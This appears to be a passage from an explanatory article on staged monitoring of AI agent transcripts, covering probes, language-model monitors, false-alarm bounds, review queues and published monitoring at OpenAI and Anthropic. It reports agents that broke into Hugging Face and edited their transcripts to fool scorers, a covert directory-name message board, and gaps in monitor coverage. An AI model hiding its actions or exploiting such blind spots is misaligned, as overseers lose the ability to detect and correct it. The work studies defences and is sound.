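This is a serious problem for a developer deciding how many reviewers to hire, because a tenfold error in the guess changes the length of the reading list roughly tenfold. It matters much less for deciding whether to fill the existing 200 slots. If the 200th transcript has a 1% chance of containing misbehavior, it is worth reading if catching that misbehavior would avoid more than $5,000 of harm, and few people would value preventing serious sabotage at less than that.

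Calibration errors matter in a similar way. If catching a case of misbehavior avoids $1 million of harm, the 1% estimate for the 200th transcript could be 200 times too high before reviewing it stopped being worthwhile. There is no such margin for error near the 20,000th transcript. To stop in the right place, the developer would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 6,000 from a chance of 1 in 40,000, and five known cases are far too few to do so.

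### Net benefit and decision curves

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to compare medical tests without first agreeing on one estimate of harm. They started from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. For a threshold t and a group of n people,

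net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

In one example, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Among 100 men, the test finds 4 of the 10 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, those 9 biopsies count as much as one cancer found, so the net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100 men. This is equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0.

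A doctor who is far more worried about missing a cancer might have a threshold of 2%. At that threshold, the test's net benefit rises to 3.8 per 100 men, but the net benefit of biopsying every man rises to 8.2, so this doctor should skip the test.

A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option, including "treat everyone" and "treat no one", against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. People who disagree about how harmful a missed case is can still agree on a test if it has the highest net benefit at all their thresholds.

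The same calculation works for the example ranking. At a threshold of 1 in 20,000, a false alarm cancels out 1/19,999 of a real case. Reading the top 200 has a net benefit of 9.99 cases a week, compared with 16.0 for the top 20,000, 14.0 for the top 100,000 and −30 for all one million. At a threshold of 1%, the net benefit is 8.1 cases a week for the top 200 and −6.1 for the top 2,000. So people with either threshold would agree that the top 200 are worth reading but disagree about hiring more reviewers.

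Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adapted the measure to limited capacity. Their "realized net benefit" is what remains of the net benefit under a capacity limit, such as an intensive care unit with only three free beds. By this measure, the developer's shortage of reviewers lowers the net benefit from 16.0 to 9.99, a loss of about six cases a week. Singh and colleagues also found that a hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, though each false positive then does more harm. A developer could likewise move engineers from other work to reviewing when an unusual number of transcripts look alarming.

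Unlike AUC, net benefit also penalizes bad calibration. In a hypothetical example from Vickers and colleagues, a model divides every predicted risk by ten, so a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and turns down the biopsy. To calculate the net benefit of reading the top 200 transcripts, the developer has to know how many of them contained misbehavior, so the result depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' verdicts.

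### How bowel cancer screening programs choose

Many countries screen for bowel cancer with a home kit that measures blood in stool, in micrograms of hemoglobin per gram. People whose result is above a cut-off go on to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A lower cut-off would find more cancers but require more colonoscopies, which are scarce.

England is lowering its bowel cancer screening cut-off from 120 to 80. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) cites modeling that predicts 36% more positive results each year, 663 more cancers found and 2,017 more high-risk polyps (growths that could turn into cancer). NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) forecasts that 35% more colonoscopies will find about 600 more cancers, an 11% increase. According to Newswav's *NHS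 bowel cancer screening shake-up in a bid to catch cases earlier*, that is around 34,000 more procedures.

These figures imply that the program now finds a cancer in roughly 1 of every 18 colonoscopies, but will find one in only 1 of every 57 additional colonoscopies. The average after the change will be about 1 in 22, which is much higher than the rate for the additional colonoscopies alone. The additional colonoscopies still seem worthwhile, since about 1 in 13 should find either a cancer or a high-risk polyp, and NHS England expects the change to save £32 million a year.

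Cancer Research UK reports that the committee considers 20 the optimal cut-off and wants programs to work toward it as capacity allows. The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, but the rollout will last until March 2028 so that screening centers can recruit staff, and England will still be well short of the goal then. The committee therefore uses something like the cost rule to choose the eventual cut-off, while the current one depends on capacity.

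The Netherlands had to move in the opposite direction. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program started in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 and soon had more referrals than its clinics could handle. Halfway through the year, it raised the cut-off to 47. At the low cut-off, 10.1% of people tested positive and the program found 6.0 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 6.3% and 4.8 per 1,000 at the high one. The low cut-off thus produced about 32 more positive tests for each additional cancer found. This figure is rough because the two groups were different people of different ages.

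The Dutch program found some of the cancers it had missed when it retested people two years later. Over both rounds, it found 7.5 and 6.9 cancers per 1,000 people with its two cut-offs, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that repeats its test can therefore use a stricter cut-off. An AI developer gets another chance to catch a model that keeps misbehaving, but a single act of sabotage leaves only one transcript, and if that transcript falls below the cut-off, nobody may ever read it.

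Results from cancer screening suggest that a precision target is a bad way to choose the cut-off. *Correlating Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Test Results with Neoplastic Findings on Colonoscopy* (Shahidi, Gentile et al., 2016) covers 20,322 people in British Columbia who had a colonoscopy after a positive fecal immunochemical test. Raising the cut-off from 10 to 20 would have increased precision for cancer by just 1.5% and missed 13.6% of the cancers.

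Doctors could also rank patients without changing the cut-off. *Screening for colorectal cancer*, a comparison of two stool tests, suggests using the amount of blood in the stool to decide who goes first when colonoscopies are in short supply. This would be ranking with an uncalibrated score, because the amount of blood isn't a probability of cancer.

### Conformal bounds on false alarms

A false-positive rate measured on a sample of harmless transcripts will differ somewhat from the true rate. Statistical techniques called conformal methods account for this difference, and they work with any score, calibrated or not. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies them to monitors that score a model's output as it is generated.

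The developer collects n harmless transcripts, gives each the highest suspicion score it reaches at any step, and chooses the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, ε. The developer then picks the lowest cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of harmless transcripts in the sample that score above it. With 999 transcripts and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 49, so the cut-off is the 50th-highest score.

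The guarantee holds because a new harmless transcript from the same source as the 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the cut-off only if it ranks in the top 50, and the chance of that is 5%.

This guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 999 transcripts, the true rate for a particular sample will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. Meeting the developer's limit of 0.02% on average requires at least 4,999 harmless transcripts, with the cut-off at the highest score among them. But the true rate would then have a 37% chance of being above 0.02% and a 5% chance of being above 0.06%, which would mean more than 600 false alarms a week.

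Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version, which keeps the true false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of samples, such as 5%. For a limit of 0.02%, it needs about three times as many harmless transcripts as the less strict version, and it usually sets a higher cut-off. With too little data, it sets no cut-off, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in one of Gao's tests, which had only 23 independent harmless cases when a 10% limit required 29. Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

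Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical solutions and on harmful conversations. The mathematical solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a Mistral model, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. False alarms stayed within the limits. On average, the monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method, which learns how the scores develop over time, flagged them later but caught more of them.

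How much the monitors caught depended on the scores they received. They caught nearly all the harmful text in one dataset with a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another with a general safety classifier. When the researchers replaced the step-by-step scores with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain, the catch rate at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. The limits in that comparison ranged from 5% to 50%, and even 5% is 250 times what the developer's reviewers could handle.

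All of these guarantees assume that the harmless transcripts in the sample and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability distribution. The assumption fails when the sample leaves out part of the traffic, such as the work of staff who build tests for deception, or when the traffic changes after the developer sets the cut-off.

Gao shows how to check for such a failure. In the test where cut-offs meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced nearly twice that rate, one monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. If these cases had been exchangeable with the earlier ones, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

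Even if the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the traffic as a whole. One of Gao's monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where all its false alarms occurred. A team whose harmless work looks suspicious could get most of the flags.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method, conformal decision theory, which adjusts its decisions as results come in. This controls risk in the long run without assuming anything about where the data come from. The method could be used to limit false alarms, since reviewers find out whether each flagged transcript was harmless.

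### Why missed cases are harder to bound

Schirmer and colleagues show that the same procedure can limit the share of misbehavior that a monitor misses. The developer applies the formula to known misbehaving transcripts instead of harmless ones, so n is the number of these transcripts and k is the number that the cut-off misses. The limits held in the mathematics experiment, where wrong solutions were plentiful. The researchers know of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers this guarantee.

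With five known cases, even a cut-off that catches all five can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/6, or 17%, on average. If the limit has to hold with 95% confidence, the lowest possible is 45%. Lowering the limit to 5% requires at least 19 known cases if it only has to hold on average, or 59 if it has to hold with 95% confidence.

A strict limit on missed cases can also produce an unmanageable number of flags, because the cut-off must be low enough to catch the known cases that the monitor ranks lowest. If four of the five known cases rank in the top 1,000 but the fifth ranks 60,000th, catching all five means flagging 60,000 transcripts, which would take the reviewers almost six years to read. Low limits on missed errors also led to many false alarms in Schirmer and colleagues' experiment.

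More known cases would not solve the problem if they differ from the unknown ones, as constructed cases may. Even the real cases are ones that someone noticed, often because the monitor scored them high or the model was clumsy, so a limit based on them probably doesn't apply to well-hidden sabotage. The developer also can't correct the cut-off for missed misbehavior as easily as for false alarms, because misbehavior in a transcript below the cut-off goes unnoticed unless someone reads the transcript anyway or the damage comes to light.

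## How can staged review stretch scarce human attention?

No study described so far shows a monitor catching most misbehavior at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the highest rate that 200 weekly review slots allow. Two weaker monitors may manage it together if the second checks only the transcripts that the first flags. In this kind of staged review, people do the last and most careful reading.

### Two checks in series

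Suppose the developer runs a probe that takes little compute over all 1,000,000 transcripts. It flags 95% of the misbehaving ones and 2% of the harmless ones. A language model then reads the flagged transcripts and passes on 80% of the misbehaving ones and 0.9% of the harmless ones.

| | Misbehaving | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 20 | 999,980 |
| Flagged by the probe | 19 | about 20,000 |
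| Passed on by the language model | 15.2 | about 180 |

Reviewers receive about 195 transcripts, within their limit of 200, and about 1 in 13 contains misbehavior. If they instead reviewed 200 of the probe's flagged transcripts chosen at random, they would find one case about every five weeks.

The combined sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.009 = 0.018%. Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, suggests the same arrangement for health programs that have nearly eliminated a tropical disease and so have few cases left to find. In one example, the first test wrongly flags 15% of healthy people and the second 1%, but together they wrongly flag only 0.15%.

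### When both checks make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates works only if the two monitors err independently. The language model must be no more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the probe flagged than one the probe didn't. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and that test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors are related.

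The general formulas appear in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep. They add a covariance to each product:

combined sensitivity = s₁s₂ + c₁

combined false-positive rate = f₁f₂ + c₂

Here c₁ is positive if the monitors tend to miss the same misbehaving transcripts, and c₂ is positive if they tend to flag the same harmless ones. The table applies the formulas to the example, keeping each monitor's error rates over all transcripts unchanged. If more than 200 transcripts get through, reviewers pick 200 of them at random.

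| Errors the monitors share | Misbehaving passed on | Harmless passed on | Cases in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 180 | 15.2 |
| They miss the same misbehavior | 16 | 180 | 16 |
| Their false alarms have a correlation of 0.1 | 15.2 | 1,500 | 2.0 |
| They miss the same misbehavior and flag the same harmless transcripts | 16 | 9,000 | 0.4 |

When both monitors miss the same misbehavior, slightly more cases reach human reviewers, because the one case the probe misses is already among the four of 20 that the language model would miss. But the developer can no longer use one monitor to check the other. If the language model reread everything the probe had rejected, it would not find the missing case, and the probe would appear to have missed nothing. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among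 people whom the first has cleared.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a stool test for bowel cancer caught nine of ten cancers. If a repeat test had erred independently, the two tests together would be expected to catch 99% of cancers, counting a cancer as caught if either test found it. But the repeat missed the same cancer as the first test, so the two together still caught only 90%.

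Shared blind spots cause more missed cases if the developer measured sensitivity on easier cases. Suppose five of the 20 transcripts contain sabotage that neither monitor can recognize, and the rates of 95% and 80% hold only for the other 15. Reviewers then receive 11.4 cases on average instead of 15.2. Adding monitors with the same blind spot would not catch the other five.

Shared false alarms are the greater threat to review capacity. Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies them by eight, and some correlation is likely, since a harmless transcript from a team that tests models for deception could easily trigger both monitors. The developer should measure the language model's false-positive rate on transcripts the probe has flagged. Nearly all of those transcripts are harmless, so the share that the language model also flags is close to its false-positive rate, and few labels are needed.

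Using two language models as the two stages is risky because they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors with accurate models from other companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither study measured errors on agent transcripts, but both suggest that using a second strong model from another company provides less independence than one might expect.

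A probe and a language model may be a better pair than two language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared monitors' scores on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information. The scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

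### What each stage has to keep

A later stage can remove the probe's false alarms, but it can't recover a case the probe has missed. An early stage therefore needs high sensitivity, even if it flags many harmless transcripts. Small losses also compound across stages. Five independent stages that each keep 95% of the misbehavior would together keep only 77%.

The last automated stage needs to be precise because its false alarms take up reviewers' time. If the language model passed on 1.8% of harmless transcripts instead of 0.9%, there would be about 375 transcripts for the 200 review slots, and reviewers who picked at random would find about eight cases instead of 15. The model's scores also need to be fine-grained enough to rank those transcripts.

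If the monitors' cut-offs stay the same, swapping the two stages doesn't change which transcripts get through, but it changes the cost. If the first stage costs C₁ per transcript, the second costs C₂, and the first passes on a share f of harmless transcripts, the average cost is about

C₁ + f × C₂.

If the language model costs 10 cents per transcript, running it on the whole week's traffic costs $100,000, while running it only on what the probe flags costs about $2,000.

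### Cheap first stages in 2025 and 2026

That cost formula comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They looked for requests about biological weapons by reusing computations that the guarded model already performs. By their illustrative figures, a probe takes 0.1% as much compute as running the guarded model, and a classifier made by retraining only the model's last layer takes about 4%. A separate classifier takes between 0.6% and 25%, depending on its size. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that takes 2%.

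Using a probe or a retrained last layer as the first stage and the most expensive classifier as the second cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the first removed many transcripts that the second would have wrongly flagged. But they did not test attackers who knew about the system. Such an attacker might only have to fool the weak first stage, because the request would then never reach the strong classifier.

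In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Anthropic paid people to extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, and counted an attack as serious if it worked on more than five.

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
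| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in series | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language-model classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the system with two language models, the first was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The first model still used 77% of the compute because it read all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision used a weighted average of the probe's and the second model's scores.

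The evidence that the probe system is also harder to attack is weak. Attackers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two language models, and that difference could easily be chance. A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals in a million transcripts, too many for 200 review slots if people had to check each one.

In Google DeepMind's study of probes, published the same month, Kramár and colleagues used two cut-offs. Their system accepted requests that the probe scored low, rejected those it scored high, and sent the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide enough to leave that ordering uncertain.

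| Error | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The choice of probe matters a great deal for a first stage. The chosen probe missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts, while a simple probe that averages over the whole text missed 99%.

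A developer building a reading list should have the language model check the transcripts with the highest probe scores as well as those in the middle band. Reviewers read from the top of the list, so harmless transcripts with the highest probe scores waste their time. Checking only the middle band saves money when the system just has to decide yes or no, because the highest scores then need no second opinion.

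### Dividing a fixed budget

Sending a transcript to a better monitor is worthwhile only if the second score improves on the first. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* sent a fixed number of an activation probe's most uncertain cases to a language model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, April 2026) proposed training a second probe to predict how much the language model would help, measured as the probability the language model gives to the correct answer minus the probability the first probe gives to it.

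In one example, the first probe correctly rated a wrist scan report as low-stakes, but the language model wrongly rated it as high-stakes. Choosing by uncertainty would have sent the report to the language model and made the result worse. The new method kept the first probe's answer. When the language model could read up to 35% of cases, the new method raised the AUC by 4.0 percentage points over choosing by uncertainty.

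The method can also leave part of the budget unused. With a weak language model and a budget of 80% of cases, it used the model on only about 35% and did better than a system that had to use the full 80%. This evidence is encouraging but indirect for a triage ranking, because half the test cases were high-stakes and the researchers trained the second probe on more than a thousand labeled examples, which a developer with five known cases of sabotage can't do.

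Developers also have to divide money between monitors and people. In 2025, Hua and colleagues studied how to combine several monitors under a cost limit (cited in Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026). One way to divide the budget is to try sending transcripts in different ranges of probe scores to the language model. For each range, the developer works out how much money is left for people and has them read the transcripts with the highest likelihood ratios given all available scores. The best range is the one that catches the most known misbehavior.

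Suppose the developer has $12,000 a week, a human review costs $50, and the language model costs 10 cents per transcript. The probe costs almost nothing to run. With a looser cut-off, the probe would flag 99% of the misbehaving transcripts and 6% of the harmless ones.

| Transcripts the language model reads | Reviews the rest can buy | Cases in those reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 15.2 |
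| 60,000 | 120 | 3.4 |

In the last row, the language model passes on about 556 transcripts, but reviewers can read only 120 of them, again chosen at random. The developer could improve that result by making the language model stricter, so it makes sense to choose both cut-offs together. With only a handful of known cases, though, the estimated likelihood ratios may rank one transcript above another that both monitors score higher. This is probably due to noise, and a sensible developer would ignore that ordering.

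How often a language model rereads a transcript also affects how much compute it needs. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every message, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. For a transcript of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, one reading covers 50,000 tokens, while rereading after every message covers about 2.5 million. One reading is usually enough for offline review because the agent has already finished.

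### The review queue

The two monitors send reviewers about 195 transcripts in an average week. That is within their capacity of 200, but the transcripts don't arrive evenly and some take longer to read than others, so a queue forms. In the simplest model from queueing theory, transcripts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per week, and reviewers work like a single server that can clear an average of μ per week, with randomly varying review times. The mean time from a transcript's arrival to the end of its review is

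1/(μ − λ) weeks.

| Arrivals per week | Mean time to clearance | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 weeks | 24 minutes |
| 190 | 0.1 weeks | 4 hours |
| 195 | 0.2 weeks | 1 working day |
| 199 | 1 week | 5 working days |
| 200 or more | No stable average | The backlog keeps growing |

Raising weekly arrivals from 190 to 199 adds less than 5% to the work but makes the wait ten times as long. With 190 arrivals, reviewers have only ten spare slots a week. If a swarm of agents leaves 1,300 suspicious transcripts at once, as OpenAI's did, the backlog takes about 130 weeks to clear, compared with 26 weeks if there are 150 ordinary arrivals. If the developer groups the swarm's transcripts as one incident and has people read ten of them, the ten spare slots are enough to finish in one week. A developer should therefore leave some review capacity unused in normal weeks and group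 duplicates before they join the queue.

Ranking shortens the wait for high-scoring transcripts and lengthens it for the rest. In the same model, suppose 40 of the 190 weekly arrivals have high scores and go to the front of the queue, though reviewers always finish the transcript they are reading. High-scoring transcripts then clear in about 26 minutes on average, while the rest take five hours instead of four. The overall average stays at four hours.

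*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulation of about a million X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a hospital in Hamburg. When an AI system moved urgent cases forward, the average time to a report for a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36. But the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the system missed some cases, which then went to the end of the queue. Moving any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long cut the longest time to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 39.

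In that simulation, the radiologists cleared the queue every day, so even a missed case got a report. An AI developer's reviewers never reach most low-ranked transcripts, and a limit on waiting time can protect only those already in the queue.

Ranking also saves little time when reviewers are not busy. With 100 arrivals a week, the average transcript is cleared in only 24 minutes, whatever the order. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models how the time saved depends on the number of readers, their speed, the arrival rate and the triage system's accuracy. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), real data on scans for blood clots in the lung agreed with such a model, and the time saved varied with how the radiologists organized their work.

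A ranking for one kind of misbehavior can also delay the discovery of another. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) found that when several tools reorder one queue, patients with a condition that none of the tools looks for can wait longer. Similarly, monitors for reward hacking and data theft could delay review of a transcript that contains a new kind of sabotage.

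Delay matters most when the harm is still growing. If an agent is leaking data and causing $10,000 of damage each working day, reviewing its transcript in half a day instead of five days avoids $45,000 of damage. If the agent did all its damage in one minute, the same delay does much less harm, though the developer still learns later how to prevent a repeat. Transcripts of agents that are still running should therefore have their own queue with plenty of spare capacity, even if their scores are somewhat lower.

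### Hiring a thousand readers

A developer could hire far more people instead of adding automated stages. The online post *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org* suggests paying people in a dedicated organization to read transcripts flagged by a very sensitive but imprecise monitor. It estimates that 1,000 readers, at $5 million a month, could read every transcript flagged during a frontier model's training and catch about 15 serious incidents a month.

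The post assumes 10 trillion tokens a month, a monitor that flags 1 transcript in 1,000, and one serious incident in every 10 million transcripts. Readers recognize 15% of the incidents they see, so they must see 100 to catch 15. At the assumed incident rate, 100 incidents implies a billion transcripts of about 10,000 tokens each. The monitor flags a million of them, so 1,000 readers would each get 1,000 a month and have about ten minutes for each. The post estimates that one person can read about a million tokens a month attentively, and it mentions software that makes readers ten times as fast. A thousand readers are enough only if the million tokens doesn't already include that speed-up. Otherwise, the organization needs 10,000 readers.

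The monitor is a bigger problem, because to reach 15 incidents it has to catch nearly all of them while flagging only 0.1% of transcripts. The strongest monitors that Hall and Thompson tested caught nearly all reward hacking, but with a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, the organization would need about 50,000 readers, costing $250 million a month.

Even if the monitor is as good as the post assumes, an automated second stage seems a much better use of money than most of the readers. Suppose a language model with 80% sensitivity and a 0.9% false-positive rate reads the million flagged transcripts, at a cost of about $50,000 ($5 per million tokens). About 9,000 false alarms and 80 of the 100 incidents would remain. Nine readers could review these at the original pace and recognize 12 incidents. Ninety readers could spend ten times as long on each transcript, and would match the 15 incidents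 recognized without the second stage if the extra time raised their success rate from 15% to 19%. If the language model shared some of the monitor's errors and its false-positive rate were therefore ten times as high, 90 readers could still review the remaining transcripts at the original pace.

The best argument for human readers is that they may recognize misbehavior that models overlook. In Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs, a researcher found two that the automated summaries had not exposed. But the proposed readers would see only transcripts that a monitor had flagged, so they could correct its false alarms but not its misses. The post suggests also reading some random transcripts. If one transcript in 10 million contains an incident, a random sample of a million a month would include one about every ten months, and the readers would probably fail to recognize it.

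Replies to the post raise other doubts. Companies would worry that readers might leak details of their training methods, though the organization could give each reader only redacted excerpts. Developers who fix only the misbehavior that readers notice could end up with models that misbehave less visibly, a risk with any form of monitoring. Readers also might not know what to look for. One reply describes a swarm of agents that built a message board out of directory names, which a reader could easily have mistaken for ordinary file handling.

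A developer that can afford more reviewers should still hire them, but have them review the transcripts that the language model passes on. With 400 review slots instead of 200, the developer in the running example could loosen the language model's cut-off, spend more time on difficult transcripts, or keep spare capacity for a sudden burst of transcripts.

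## What have monitoring pipelines at AI companies found?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use staged review to watch the agents that work inside their companies, and both have published some of the results. In each pipeline, monitors scan some share of the traffic and flag a small part of it. People then read some of the flagged transcripts and confirm misbehavior in some of them.

If monitors read a share c of the traffic and flag a share s of the misbehavior in it, and people read every flagged transcript and recognize a share q of the misbehavior, the share of all misbehavior that the company catches is

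c × s × q,

provided that misbehavior is equally common in the traffic the monitors don't read. In the running example, the probe and the language model read everything and together flag 76% of misbehaving transcripts. If reviewers recognize 90% of those, the developer catches about 14 of the week's 20 cases. If the monitors read only a quarter of the traffic, it catches three or four. Lowering the cut-off can't recover the rest, because transcripts that no monitor has read don't have a score.

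### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the system had been running for five months and had monitored tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 of them triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real run triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

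If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 100 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 runs. That is about 46 alerts a week, few enough for people to read them all. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate for ordinary work was lower. These figures don't give the monitor's precision, which also depends on how many alerts reviewers confirmed, or its sensitivity, which depends on how many cases it missed.

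The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor is good at recognizing scheming. If it catches 90% of scheming runs, two such runs would have had a 99% chance of triggering at least one alert. If it catches only 10%, even 28 such runs would have had a 5% chance of triggering none.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, and it found others. This is a useful check because employees' reports don't depend on the monitor's score. But employees report only what they notice, so the check provides little evidence about sabotage that both they and the monitor would miss.

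Coverage was lower for agents in general than for coding agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 estimating how much of its agents' work the company monitored. They estimated that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The estimate applies to the system as of July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it. It doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure, because agents do more than code.

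If misbehavior were spread evenly across transcripts, 75% to 94% coverage would leave between one and five of the developer's 20 weekly cases without a score. But misbehavior may not be spread evenly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was not running at the time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If this hindsight judgment is right, the team missed that warning only because the monitor was not running.

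Coverage is also less useful if agents can alter their transcripts. Henry reports that the Hugging Face agents researched how to edit or delete theirs because they expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A monitor may rank an altered transcript correctly based on its contents and still miss what the agent did.

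OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists a longer chain of checks: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Any of the first four steps can therefore filter out a case of misbehavior before a person sees it.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents and simulated attacks test the system only on misbehavior that somebody has already noticed or imagined.

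The public sees only the few cases that remain at the end of this process. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Ten days later, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If there were 30,000 and a person had to read each one, the reviewers in the running example would need almost three years. Dividing six by 30,000 would not give the monitors' precision, because an episode under examination may turn out to be harmless and OpenAI does not present the six reports as a count of all confirmed cases.

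### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, among the company's safeguards. The report rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as very low but not negligible. A second report in August raised the rating to low.

The details of the monitoring in the August report come from the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written by a security blogger. Two monitors read Anthropic's internal traffic. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the monitored model wrote, and the other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt. The last column of the table shows how many of 20 misbehaving runs a monitor would read on average if all 20 were in that row's kind of traffic and the company sampled whole runs.

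| Traffic | Monitor reads | Share sampled | Misbehaving runs read, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent software | Output | All | 20 |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 1 |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 5 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.04 |
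| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.004 |

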